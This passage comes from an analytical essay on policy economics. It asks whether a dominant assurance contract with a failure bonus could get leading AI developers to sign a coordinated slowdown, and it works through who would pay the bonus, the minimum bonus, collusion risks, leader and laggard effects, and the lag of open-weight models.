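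The second of these would not need everyone to sign, but it might not reach its threshold until late in the race. Vitalik Buterin (2026) argues in *Contra Scott on SURA* that until then, the companies would speed up to gain as large a lead as possible, on the grounds that they were the good ones. He thinks this is in practice the same as openly racing to dominate everyone else. His objection also applies to a conditional pledge with no deadline, since a company can sign one and keep racing for years.

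Anthropic's defenders can now point to sacrifices it has already made. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) said the pause was more than a delay, because Anthropic was also making other sacrifices, such as moving researchers away from capability work. Investors didn't seem alarmed, and Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading the day of the news. Amodei claims that the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, only partly agrees. He thinks Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't.

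These measures at least partly meet Sacks's dare. They also show that Anthropic will make some sacrifices alone, which a conditional pledge couldn't have shown. It is still unknown whether it would make the much larger sacrifice of a long slowdown, even if its rivals slowed down too.

The other charge, which several critics make, is that a slowdown would suit Anthropic too well. The Executive Brief reports that Francesco Bianchi, an economist at Johns Hopkins, considers a freeze a convenient request for a market leader to make. An analysis published by Fudan University describes Anthropic's safety message as part of a broader strategy to strengthen its market position. Luis Garicano of the London School of Economics suspects that frontier companies want to frighten people about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because these models threaten the companies' profits. He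 expects the companies to seek rules that allow only "trusted developers".

Garicano's worry is mainly about regulation, since a contract between frontier labs wouldn't stop anyone else from releasing a model. Bianchi's point does apply to a contract. A voluntary contract can work only if its signers expect to gain, and a company that gains from a joint slowdown has a reason to keep its promise. But if the leader gains because the slowdown keeps the companies in the same order, the companies behind it have a reason to refuse to sign.

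### How close they come to a dominant assurance contract

None of these proposals includes a payment on failure. They also differ in their other terms.

| Proposal | What is promised | When the promise takes effect | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI's charter (2018)** | To stop competing with a rival and help it | When OpenAI judges that a careful rival is close to AGI | OpenAI |
| **Open letter (2023)** | Nothing by most signers, who ask labs to pause for six months | No set number of labs | Governments, if labs don't act |
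| ***Coordinated Pausing* (2023)** | To stop related work | When a developer's model fails its tests | The public, the developers, a shared auditor or the law |
| **If-then commitments (from 2023)** | To add protections or hold back a model | When the company's own model becomes dangerous | Mostly the company |
| **Researchers' pledge (May 2026)** | To stop capability work | When enough peers pledge | The researchers themselves |
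| **Anthropic's statement (June 2026)** | An expectation that it would slow down or pause | When other frontier developers verifiably do so | Nobody yet |
| ***Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026)** | Nothing | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| **Amodei's first essay (September 2026)** | To admit outside evaluators | Immediately | Anthropic, with evaluators reporting on it |
| **White House Accord (September 2026)** | Controls and audits | On signing | Companies, their auditors and their boards |
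| **Anthropic's measures (November 2026)** | A 14-day wait and a six-week delay, among others | Immediately | Anthropic |

The researchers' pledge is the closest in form to a dominant assurance contract. It already has a threshold and would need only a sponsor and a failure bonus, though the contract would be between employees rather than companies. Anthropic's June statement is the closest of the companies' own offers, but a sponsor would first have to turn it into a contract with named parties, a definite amount of slowing and somebody to settle disputes. Until then, a bonus would be useless, because nobody could tell whether the agreement had failed and the bonus was due.

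The agreement in *Coordinated Pausing* has more of these terms than the others do. A sponsor could make it take effect only if every leading developer signed, and could pay the signers if any developer refused. The accord, the if-then policies and Anthropic's November measures apply whether or not rivals do the same, so a failure bonus would have no role in them. The petition and the open letter are requests to others, and under the charter one developer would help another instead of both slowing down.

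Amodei's waiting period may be the best starting point for a real contract. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait on its own and wants a law that would require everyone to wait 60 to 90 days. It seems willing to wait the extra 46 to 76 days for each new model only if its rivals do too. A sponsor could offer the leading developers a contract that would require each to wait 60 days if all of them signed, and would pay the signers a bonus if any refused. This promise is narrower than "slow down", and a developer could estimate how much money it would cost. However, Amodei proposed the wait as a law, and OpenAI has argued that governments should set such rules, so neither has offered to sign a private version.

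## Who would pay the bonus, and how large would it have to be?

A failure bonus only has to cover what a developer loses by signing, which may be far less than what it would lose by slowing down. Whether or not the contract takes effect, signing requires legal work, managers' time and some preparation, and it may worry investors.

### What a developer would need to be offered

Suppose every developer has to sign. For any one of them, let p be the probability that all the others sign, g its gain from a joint slowdown, F the failure bonus and s its cost of signing. Refusing is worth 0, because the contract then fails and the developer gets nothing. Signing brings g with probability p and F otherwise, so the developer signs if

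pg + (1 − p)F > s.

This is what Tabarrok's cutoff rule reduces to when a single refusal is enough to sink the contract. Rearranged, it gives the smallest bonus that works:

F > (s − pg)/(1 − p).

If p = 0.1, g = $2 billion and s = $500 million (all invented figures), the chance of a slowdown is worth 0.1 × $2 billion, or $200 million, to the developer. The bonus has to cover the other $300 million of the signing cost. Because the developer has only a 90% chance of collecting the bonus, F has to exceed $300 million / 0.9, or about $333 million.

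With three rivals, p is about 0.1 even if each is nearly as likely to sign as not (about 46%), independently of the others. With five such rivals, p drops to about 0.02.

The table shows how the smallest bonus changes with p and g if signing still costs $500 million.

| Chance that all the others sign | Gain of $1 billion | Gain of $2 billion | Gain of $4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0%** | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
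| **10%** | $444 million | $333 million | $111 million |
| **20%** | $375 million | $125 million | None needed |
| **30%** | $286 million | None needed | None needed |

No figure is above $500 million. If a developer's gain from the slowdown exceeds its cost of signing, s, then a bonus slightly larger than s is enough, however low the probability, p, it assigns to its rivals signing. The sponsor therefore doesn't need to know p, but it does need an estimate of s, which developers have a reason to exaggerate.

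Under the formula, a developer that would lose $2 billion from a joint slowdown would need a bonus of more than $778 million if p is 10%, $3 billion if p is 50%, and $23 billion if p is 90%. Such a developer would sign hoping that the contract failed, and only a success payment could make it want the contract to take effect.

### What the sponsor could owe

Under a unanimity threshold, the contract fails if any developer refuses, and the sponsor then owes the bonus F to each developer that signed. The sponsor owes the most, (n − 1)F, when exactly one of the n developers refuses, and nothing when all of them do. With four developers, the maximum is about $1 billion for a bonus of $333 million, or $1.5 billion for a bonus of $500 million.

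A sponsor could instead divide a fixed budget among whoever signs, as in *Designing Refund Bonus Schemes for Provision Point Mechanism in Civic Crowdfunding* (2018). A budget of $1.5 billion would give three signers $500 million each, or a lone signer the full amount. The sponsor's maximum loss is the same as with a fixed bonus per signer, but it would lose that much after almost any failure, and each signer would be better off if more of its rivals refused. The fixed bonus seems the better choice for such a small group.

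Either way, the last developer to decide has some power over the sponsor. If three have signed and the sponsor will owe each of them $500 million if the fourth refuses, the sponsor saves $1.5 billion when the fourth signs. The fourth can therefore demand a large part of that for its signature, even if it wanted the slowdown all along. A sponsor could protect itself by committing to give the $1.5 billion to another cause if everyone signs, because it would then save nothing by giving in.

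### Could a cash bonus matter to companies this rich?

Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). OpenAI took in $10 billion and had an operating loss of about $13.5 billion (Dina 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*). The table's figures for Google and Meta are their 2026 capital spending plans, which cover more than AI (Fitzgerald 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*).

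| Developer | Measure | Average per day | Time to reach $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | Revenue of $17 billion in a quarter | $185 million | 2.7 days |
| **OpenAI** | Revenue of $10 billion in a quarter | $109 million | 4.6 days |
| **Google** | Capital spending of $195–205 billion in a year | About $550 million | 22 hours |
| **Meta** | Capital spending of $135–145 billion in a year | About $380 million | 1.3 days |

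An extra $500 million would matter little to Anthropic, which had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. OpenAI needs cash more. It is struggling to close a $20 billion funding round and expects to burn through $45 billion this year, but at that rate $500 million would last about four days.

The bonus could still be useful, because it only has to outweigh the cost of signing. Legal fees and managers' time surely come to much less than $500 million, but investors' reaction is a bigger worry. Anthropic is worth about $1.4 trillion, so if signing a contract that then failed lowered its share price by 0.1%, its shareholders would lose $1.4 billion. Insuring each developer against a 1% fall in a company of that size would take a bonus of $14 billion, and the sponsor could owe $42 billion to three developers.

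Nobody knows how investors would react to a developer signing. Anthropic's shares rose the morning it announced its six-week training delay, so signing might cost it nothing. OpenAI is still trying to raise money and may have more to fear from looking hesitant.

The slowdown would be far more expensive than signing. OpenAI forecasts that its revenue will grow from $35 billion this year to about $105 billion next year. If a slowdown set that growth back by two months, OpenAI would lose very roughly $12 billion of next year's revenue. Leaving chips idle might not save much, because some of Anthropic's computing contracts require it to pay for capacity it doesn't use (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). These losses reduce g, and a failure bonus can't make up for them.

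### Who could stand behind the promise

Developers would be foolish to rely on any sponsor's word alone. The simplest remedy is for the sponsor to deposit the full (n − 1)F with a neutral bank before anyone signs, and instruct the bank to pay out if the deadline passes before every developer has signed.

A philanthropist who wants AI to slow down has the right incentives, because if the contract succeeds, they get the slowdown and pay no bonus. The very richest donors could afford a billion dollars or so, but some of the most likely ones have ties to a developer. Anthropic's costs in the third quarter included $2 billion in charges for a programme that matches its employees' donations, which is more than the sponsor in the example could owe. But if people with a stake in Anthropic paid for the contract, OpenAI might suspect that they had written its terms to suit Anthropic. If the contract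 failed, even an independent foundation would have to explain to its trustees why $1.5 billion meant for charity had gone to some of the world's most valuable companies.

Governments could pay more easily, but a legislature may have to approve the money, and the next administration might try to take it back. The US government would benefit from the added safety, but it may care more about staying ahead of China. A government that wanted a slowdown could also order one by law instead of paying companies for failing to agree. Countries with no frontier developer have a clearer interest in success, since they share the danger and get little of the profit. Ten of them could cover $1.5 billion by putting up $150 million each.

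An insurer might take on the sponsor's risk for a fee, as insurers do with hole-in-one prizes at golf tournaments. If there were an even chance that exactly one developer would refuse, and the contract otherwise succeeded, the expected payout would be $750 million, and the fee would have to be higher than that. Setting the fee would be close to guesswork because there is no record of similar contracts.

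Insurers also worry about adverse selection, which LawAI, a think tank, describes as attracting and underpricing too many high-risk clients. A sponsor would be especially keen to buy the policy if it had privately heard that one developer would refuse to sign. LawAI adds that insurers can reject a claim if the policyholder has broken the policy's terms. Developers would therefore want a policy that paid them directly, whatever the sponsor had done. The insurer would gain if the contract succeeded, and more so if it also covered developers against lawsuits over accidents.

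The developers could also pay the bonus themselves. Suppose each of the four puts $1.5 billion into a common pool. If all four sign the contract, they get their money back. If one refuses, the other three divide its $1.5 billion and gain $500 million each. (A deposit forfeited on breach would instead punish developers that sign and then cheat.) The pool needs no outside sponsor, and everyone can see that the money is there. It also gives a mildly reluctant developer a reason to sign, since refusing costs it $1.5 billion.

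A developer planning not to sign wouldn't pay into the pool. The other three would then have only their own money to divide, so the bonus would be zero. A pool can work only if developers commit to it before they know whether they will want to sign, perhaps while the terms of the slowdown are still undecided. Even then, three members could gain by pushing for terms that the fourth was sure to reject.

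### Compute, contracts and lighter rules

A bonus paid in computing power might be worth more to a developer than it cost the sponsor. Anthropic blamed its third-quarter operating loss mainly on computing capacity bought at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under its long-term deals. A cloud company with idle chips could offer some of them cheaply. But developers would receive the chips just as the contract failed and the race continued, and could use them to develop AI faster.

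Cloud and chip companies would also be strange sponsors, because they sell to all the competing developers. Amazon plans $220 billion of capital spending this year. If the contract succeeded and the slowdown threatened the return on even 1% of that, Amazon would have $2.2 billion of investment at risk, more than the $1.5 billion it would owe as sponsor if the contract failed.

Governments could also offer to guarantee a developer's loans. Dina reports that OpenAI has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive. If a guarantee lowered the interest on $20 billion of debt by 2 percentage points, OpenAI would save $400 million a year. The government would pay nothing up front, but it would take on the risk that OpenAI couldn't repay. The guarantee would also make the AI race cheaper to run.

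A government could also promise that, if the contract failed, it would buy AI services only from signers. At a profit margin of 10%, $5 billion of public contracts would be worth as much as a cash bonus of $500 million. The government would be buying the services anyway, and signers would take some of the business from the refuser, which makes refusing less attractive. But signers would have good reason to doubt that the government would keep this promise if the refuser raced ahead and built the best model, because an army or intelligence agency would want to use it.

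Favourable regulatory treatment costs the least money but is probably the worst option. If the contract failed and signers got lighter testing rules or protection from lawsuits, they would face fewer checks just when they had gone back to racing. Processing their paperwork faster while keeping the same tests would do less harm, but would also be worth less to them. Any such promise is also hard to believe because a later government can change the rules.

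### How the bonus could backfire

Under a unanimity threshold, a developer that refuses to sign triggers a bonus for every rival that signed. Suppose each dollar a rival receives costs the refuser ten cents in lost business. With three signers and a bonus of $500 million each, refusing costs it $150 million. That could persuade a developer that was nearly indifferent to signing. But if the slowdown would cost a developer $3 billion, each rival's bonus would have to exceed $10 billion before it signed. It would then be signing under pressure and would have reason to look for a way out later.

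Developers might also collude to make the contract fail. One would refuse to sign, the others would collect the bonus, and they would all share the money. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much they value the slowdown. In the example, where each of the four developers gains $2 billion from slowing down and spends $500 million on signing, success is worth $6 billion to the group. Failure with three signers is worth 3 × (F − 0.5) billion dollars, where F is each signer's bonus in billions, so collusion is better for the group only if the bonus is above $2.5 billion. *Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses* has a similar cap on the bonus pool for crowdfunding.

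If none of the developers wants the slowdown, any profit from the contract's failure would tempt them to make it fail. A bonus close to the true cost of signing leaves almost nothing to share. But suppose the developers had told the sponsor that signing would cost each of them $500 million when it really cost $50 million. If the bonus were $500 million and one of the four refused, the three signers would make $1.35 billion in total after the cost of signing, or about $340 million for each developer if they shared it equally with the refuser. A secret deal like this would be risky, since any of the four could expose it. But if the sponsor repeated its offer every year, the developers could take turns refusing, without having to pay one another. A sponsor can avoid that by making the offer only once.

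If the contract failed, the sponsor's payout would also help fund the race it wanted to slow. A payout of $1.5 billion would add little. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, the four companies Fitzgerald tracks, plan to invest between $720 billion and $740 billion this year. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that OpenAI's estimate of its future computing bill rose by $256 billion between February and July. But a sponsor that insured developers against a 1% fall in their share price might owe $42 billion, almost as much as OpenAI expects to burn this year.

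The sponsor could require signers to spend the bonus on safety, but a developer that already has a safety budget could cut it by the same amount and spend the savings on chips. Sending the money to independent safety researchers of each signer's choice would be safer, and would also leave colluders with no cash to share. But developers would value such a bonus less. If a developer valued a dollar given to outside researchers at only 50 cents, the bonus would have to be twice as large to get its signature.

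## Why might a developer refuse to sign?

Most reasons for refusing concern what would happen if the contract succeeded, and a failure bonus can't change those consequences. The bonus can help a developer that would accept the slowdown but fears how investors, customers or rivals will react if it signs.

### Leaders and laggards

A slowdown sets back a leader and a laggard by different amounts, depending on the rule. Suppose developer A scores 100 on an agreed measure of capability and B scores 90. B may be catching up, gaining 6 points a month while A gains 4, or both may gain 5. The table shows A's lead with no contract and under three possible rules. A negative number means B is ahead.

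| Rule | B catching up, after 6 months | B catching up, after 12 months | Equal speeds, after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No contract** | −2 | −14 | 10 |
| **Both pause for six months** | 10 | −2 | 10 |
| **Both go at half speed for a year** | 4 | −2 | 10 |
| **Nobody goes above 110 for a year** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The pause and the half-speed rule each remove six months of progress, so each developer reaches the same level after a year under either rule. But if B is moving faster than A, the pause keeps it 10 points behind at a time when it would otherwise have taken the lead. If both move at the same speed, neither rule shrinks A's lead. Half speed makes that lead more valuable, because B needs four months instead of two to reach the level where A started. A cap hurts A most when their speeds are equal, because B catches up while A waits.

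A developer that is behind its rivals might refuse to sign because a pause could keep it from catching up. Wheatley (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta's agentic AI efforts aren't progressing as fast* that Meta's chief executive admitted in early July that its work on AI agents was going more slowly than he had hoped. By mid-October, he was telling the Financial Times that Meta had reached the frontier, according to Forlini (2026) in *Meta’s Muse models reach the AI frontier*. His claim rests partly on Meta's own benchmarks, though the testing firm Vals ranked Meta's new model first on cybersecurity tasks. If Meta had paused from July to October, it would have lost the months in which it says it caught up.

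The forum post *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* argues that delay hurts laggards less, because a few weeks is little compared with a gap of several months. That seems right for a lab that would have stayed the same distance behind, but wrong for one that is gaining as fast as Meta was.

Leading developers have less to fear from most of these rules. Karpf (2026) writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is winning the race and that its pacing proposals all benefit Anthropic. Amodei says coordinated pacing would buy time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The table supports his claim if he means a pause or a proportional slowdown.

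A sponsor could choose a compromise. If the developers' full speeds are equal, A might go at half speed for two months while B continued at full speed, cutting A's lead from 10 points to 5 before both slowed down. No rule can improve both developers' positions, though, because each point B gains on A is a point A loses. Each developer has to decide whether the added safety is worth more than the position it gives up. If the safety isn't worth more, only a success payment can make up the difference.

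### How dangerous each developer thinks racing is

Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Zuckerberg, by contrast, complained in an interview of "a lot of rhetoric that is filled with doom" (Reuters, *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown*, 2026). He saw no need for industrywide coordination and said each lab should take whatever time it needs when it finds a problem.

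He also thinks Meta already does this. ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) quotes him on Meta's AI agent, Muse, which the company delayed for several months to make it safer: "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would." He argues that liability and customers' expectations give every lab enough reason to be careful. But these incentives do less to prevent a catastrophe that would mostly hurt other people.

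Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, is more worried than Zuckerberg. Zhao signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) with a comment that AI was advancing at a rate "our society might not be ready for". According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, he signed it the same day Zuckerberg attacked rival labs for their talk of doom. Zhao may want only the option of a later slowdown. Still, the two presumably have access to the same models and test results, which suggests that sharing more information wouldn't be enough to settle their disagreement. Zuckerberg controls most of Meta's votes, so he decides whether Meta signs the contract.

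Google DeepMind looks more willing. In July its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, called for an AI standards body (Deutscher, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body*). He wants it to review models before launch, and he has also backed Amodei's call in general terms. But Google would have to sign the contract, and Hassabis runs only one part of the company.

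Musk also supports slowing down, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), but he signed the 2023 open letter and still launched xAI, now SpaceXAI, that year.

A sponsor could make these disagreements matter less by tying the slowdown to a shared test of dangerous capabilities, as in *Coordinated Pausing*. Suppose a developer would lose 3 from a slowdown but thinks there is only a 5% chance that any model will fail the test. It then expects to lose 0.15 by signing, so a success payment just above 0.15 would be enough. Without the test, the payment would have to exceed 3. A more worried developer would expect the slowdown to happen more often, and so would value the contract more. Agreeing on the test would be difficult, since a sceptic will push for one that models rarely fail.

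### Investors, data centres and customers

The leading developers have raised enormous sums on the expectation of rapid progress. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, an analysis of the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the company's core plan is to have AI build better AI. Anthropic told investors that it would otherwise lose to its rivals. A contract that limited automated research would therefore restrict what Anthropic says its business depends on. But if every serious rival accepted the same limit, Anthropic would have much less reason to fear losing to them.

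Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Spread evenly over ten years, they would cost about $6.7 billion a month, whether or not Anthropic was training anything. Witman (2026) reports in *A 44-minute call and a memo* that Meta's capital spending this year is about double last year's, and that its finance chief warned Zuckerberg that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms".

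These bills are a strong reason to refuse a contract that leaves chips idle, but a weaker reason to refuse one that only restricts research, because a developer as short of computing capacity as Anthropic could use the spare chips to serve customers. Zuckerberg wants developers to commit most of their computing power to serving people instead of racing to build self-improving AI, which is close to what a contract restricting only research would require.

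So far, investors have tolerated talk of pacing. Anthropic's shares closed 17% above their offer price on their first day of trading, although US stock indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The sale was the largest on record (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). But by Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic promised in its prospectus only to admit outside evaluators and left the rest of the pacing plan to the whole industry. Investors were buying shares in a company that had said it wouldn't slow down alone, so the first-day gain tells us little about how they would react to a binding contract. Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge* advises investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow product releases.

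OpenAI has said it won't go public this year while it continues its safety work. It therefore doesn't have to publish a prospectus yet, but it still needs private investors.

Customers may react faster. Hornstein, in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers*, reports that Anthropic's and OpenAI's pledges unsettled some startups that buy from them. A startup that fears its supplier will fall behind can switch to a faster one, but it has less reason to if all the leading suppliers slow down together. A signer is therefore most exposed if the contract fails. If Anthropic lost 1% of its business after a failed attempt, it would lose about $170 million a quarter at its recent revenue. A failure bonus could cover several months of that loss.

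### What directors owe shareholders

Directors of an ordinary US company generally must act in good faith for the benefit of the company and its shareholders. Courts rarely overrule a business decision that directors made carefully and without a conflict of interest. Directors could therefore defend a joint slowdown as a way to protect the company's value.

Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion and the slowdown would cost it $10 billion. Its shareholders would break even if the slowdown reduced by one percentage point the chance of a disaster that wiped out the company. They may not be able to rely on insurance instead, since according to Nolan, Anthropic's prospectus warns that even the entire insurance industry might not have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. But a director who put the total risk at half a percent couldn't justify the slowdown this way, because eliminating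 that risk would be worth only $5 billion to shareholders, and the calculation leaves out harm to everyone else.

Directors of a public benefit corporation have to consider that harm. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". OpenAI's business took the same legal form in 2025. This status gives directors more freedom to sign but doesn't oblige them to, since they still decide how to balance these considerations.

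Who controls the company probably matters more. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company elects most of Anthropic's directors, and the founders' special share carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If Anthropic's founders wanted to sign, outside shareholders would have little power to stop them.

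Executives may still resist a delay that makes them miss their targets. In *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) suggests that boards ask their finance chiefs to model a 90-day delay, including computing bills, obligations to customers and the effect on pay. A sponsor could ask a developer for the same estimate before setting a success payment, although a developer hoping for a large payment would have reason to overstate the cost.

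### Promises that stop fitting

A developer might also refuse because it can't predict what it will need to do in a year. A developer that didn't sign might catch up, or researchers might solve a safety problem that the slowdown was meant to give them time to work on. Developers have changed their voluntary commitments when those became inconvenient.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best-known example. In the first version, published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training whenever its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. Under the current policy, Sharma reports, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgement on whether a plan is safe enough. They can rely heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the risk that other AI systems already pose, but only if the board and the trust explicitly approve.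 OpenAI gave itself a similar exception in 2025.

The forum post *What could be more topical on the EAF* makes the broader accusation that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that the company wouldn't push the frontier. It says the company later released models that it described as pushing the frontier, without clearly acknowledging a change of policy. An impression is weaker than a written promise, but a rival might reasonably consider both when deciding whether to trust Anthropic's signature.

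These changes are partly an argument for a contract. Both companies made exceptions because their rivals might not hold back, and a contract binding those rivals would remove that excuse. But the changes also make it harder for rivals to believe that a signer will keep its word.

The earlier example with four developers shows roughly how much they need to trust each other. Suppose all four have signed, and a developer that keeps its word gets 10 if the other three do too and −5 if any of them cheats. If each rival is equally likely to comply, independently of the others, that probability has to be above 69% for the slowdown to be better than racing. Now suppose the contract releases everyone once cheating is discovered, which takes a tenth of the period. An honest signer then loses only 0.5 if a rival cheats, and the required probability falls to 36%. An exit clause can therefore reduce the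 trust developers need, provided they notice cheating quickly.

*What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* proposes that developers delay their next major release by two weeks, then lengthen the minimum gap between releases by two weeks at a time, up to a ceiling such as 12 or 24 weeks. They could shorten the gap again if an outsider raced ahead. Developers would give up very little at first, and everyone could see when a rival released a model. But a developer could obey the rule while training much stronger models in private and using them for research, which is what worries Amodei most.

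A fixed end date with an option to renew could also reassure a hesitant developer. But every clause that makes it easier to leave also makes the slowdown less dependable, and a right to leave at will would remove almost all of the commitment.

### Holding out for better terms

Even developers that all want a slowdown might fail to agree on one. Suppose four developers would each gain 10 from the contract, but one refuses to sign unless the others pay it a total of 5. It gets 15 if they agree, and nothing if they don't, because the contract fails. Since it would get 10 by simply signing, holding out is worthwhile if it thinks the others are more than two-thirds likely to give in. If two developers try this at once, the contract could easily fail even though both want it.

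A failure bonus of 1 helps a little, because the other three then lose a total of 27 instead of 30 if the contract fails, which gives them slightly less reason to give in. The holdout could also press the sponsor for better terms, but the sponsor can protect itself by making a single offer with a deadline and refusing to negotiate.

Developers may hold out over the rules as well as money. A developer that is ahead will want a pause, while one that is behind may want a cap. Karpf accuses Amodei of asking the government to impose testing and auditing practices that Anthropic has already adopted, which would cost Anthropic less than its rivals. Whatever his motive, a rival has reason to be wary of a contract that Anthropic wrote. A neutral sponsor could write the terms instead, but it would need advice from people who understand the technology, many of whom work for the developers.

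A developer might also worry that signing first would look weak, though it doesn't have to. When Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators, Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. But that step was fairly easy to copy, and a slowdown wouldn't be. Zuckerberg presented Meta's refusal to join as leadership, on the grounds that Meta had delayed Muse without waiting for anyone. Karpf thinks people read Amodei's essay as responsible or self-serving according to what they already thought of him, and they would probably read his signature the same way. Keeping signatures private until the deadline would avoid the problem of signing first.

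### What a failure bonus could offset

The table separates the losses that a developer suffers by signing from those it would suffer in the slowdown.

| Obstacle | What a failure bonus could do | What might help more |
|---|---|---|
| **Nervous investors or customers** | Cover losses if the contract fails | Announcing all signatures together |
| **Looking weak by signing first** | Compensate the signer if others refuse | Collecting signatures privately |
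| **Holding out for better terms** | Make the other signers slightly less willing to give in | One offer with a deadline |
| **Directors' duties** | Make signing easier to defend, but not the slowdown | A careful estimate of the risks and costs |
| **Losing a lead, or staying behind** | Nothing | A different rule, or a success payment |
| **Thinking the risk is small** | Nothing | A slowdown that depends on a shared test |
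| **Idle data centres and lost growth** | Nothing | Restricting research but not sales |
| **A promise that may stop fitting, or that rivals may break** | Nothing | An end date and an exit clause |

Zuckerberg's stated objections are about the risk and the need for coordination, so a bonus wouldn't answer them. The leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI have all expressed some support for slowing down. If they meant it, the main things holding them back could be doubts about one another and what they would lose in a failed attempt, and a bonus might get all four to sign. But the contract would fail if it also required Meta's signature and Meta refused. A sponsor that had promised each signer $500 million would then owe the four $2 billion.

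## What happens if some developers stay outside?

A sponsor could get around Meta's refusal by not requiring Meta's signature. But Meta would then keep racing while the signers slowed down, which would make the slowdown worth less to the signers. More generally, requiring any developer's signature gives that developer a veto, but a developer that isn't required to sign may stay out and catch up with the signers or overtake them.

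### Whom to require

Requiring more developers to sign gives more of them a veto. If each developer has a 90% chance of signing, independently of the others, a unanimity contract has a 66% chance of taking effect with four developers, 43% with eight and 28% with twelve. A failure bonus makes developers that want the slowdown more likely to sign, but a longer list is more likely to include one that doesn't want it.

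For each developer, the sponsor can ask whether the others would still gain from slowing down if that developer kept racing. If they would, that developer may join but shouldn't be able to block the contract by refusing. If they wouldn't, as in the example where three signers lose 5 each because the fourth developer races, the contract has to require that developer's signature.

A count of signatures is a poor threshold, because "any four of six" could leave out the two leaders. The contract could instead name the developers that must sign, or require that the signers together hold a stated share of the industry's computing power. Suppose five developers hold 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10%, and the threshold is 75%. Only the largest could then block the contract alone, and it could still take effect if the two smallest both stayed out.

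### How much delay the outsiders allow

Suppose the strongest outsider is three months behind the signers and keeps improving at the signers' old speed. The outsider catches up in three months if the signers pause, or in six if they slow to half speed. Either way, the best AI in the world is then three months behind where it would have been.

A pause by the signers delays the frontier only until an outsider catches up with them. Pausing for longer adds no further delay and only puts the signers behind. For example, if the outsider starts three months behind, a six-month pause delays the frontier by three months and leaves the signers three months behind the outsider. The signers can therefore delay the frontier by at most the outsider's initial lag, and as that lag shrinks toward zero, so does the value of slowing down.

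The best public evidence on outsiders concerns open-weight models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each model's lag from the date a publicly available closed model first matched its score. On December 3, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the lag had averaged four months since January on its own index. Its *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) reported a longer lag in cybersecurity.

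The table assumes that outsiders keep improving at the signers' old speed.

| Measure | Current lag | Time to catch up if signers go at half speed | Time to catch up if signers pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Kimi K3.1 Pro** | 3 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| **Best open-weight models, average since January** | 4 months | 8 months | 4 months |
| **Amazon Ergo** | 6 months | 12 months | 6 months |
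| **Open-weight models in cybersecurity** | 6–7 months | 12–14 months | 6–7 months |

The true lags may be longer. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Developers can also tune a model to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 8 to 10 months on benchmarks with private data, compared with 4 to 6 months on public ones. Outsiders that learn from the leaders' models would also improve more slowly once the leaders slowed down.

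Developers outside the contract may be improving faster than the leaders. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that the length of tasks that open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models, and that open models are about 4.4 months behind. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. It would take them about five months if the closed developers halved their rate of progress, and about three if the closed developers stopped.

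These figures support a modest contract. By Lifland's estimates, a 60- to 90-day wait after each new model would delay the full automation of AI research by less than Kimi's lag, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by somewhat more. A year-long pause would be far too long unless the strongest outsiders joined it.

### New companies started by old staff

People who now work for the signers may later start companies that stay outside the contract. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, started Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 and had raised $1 billion by September. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, raised $2 billion for Thinking Machines Lab in 2025.

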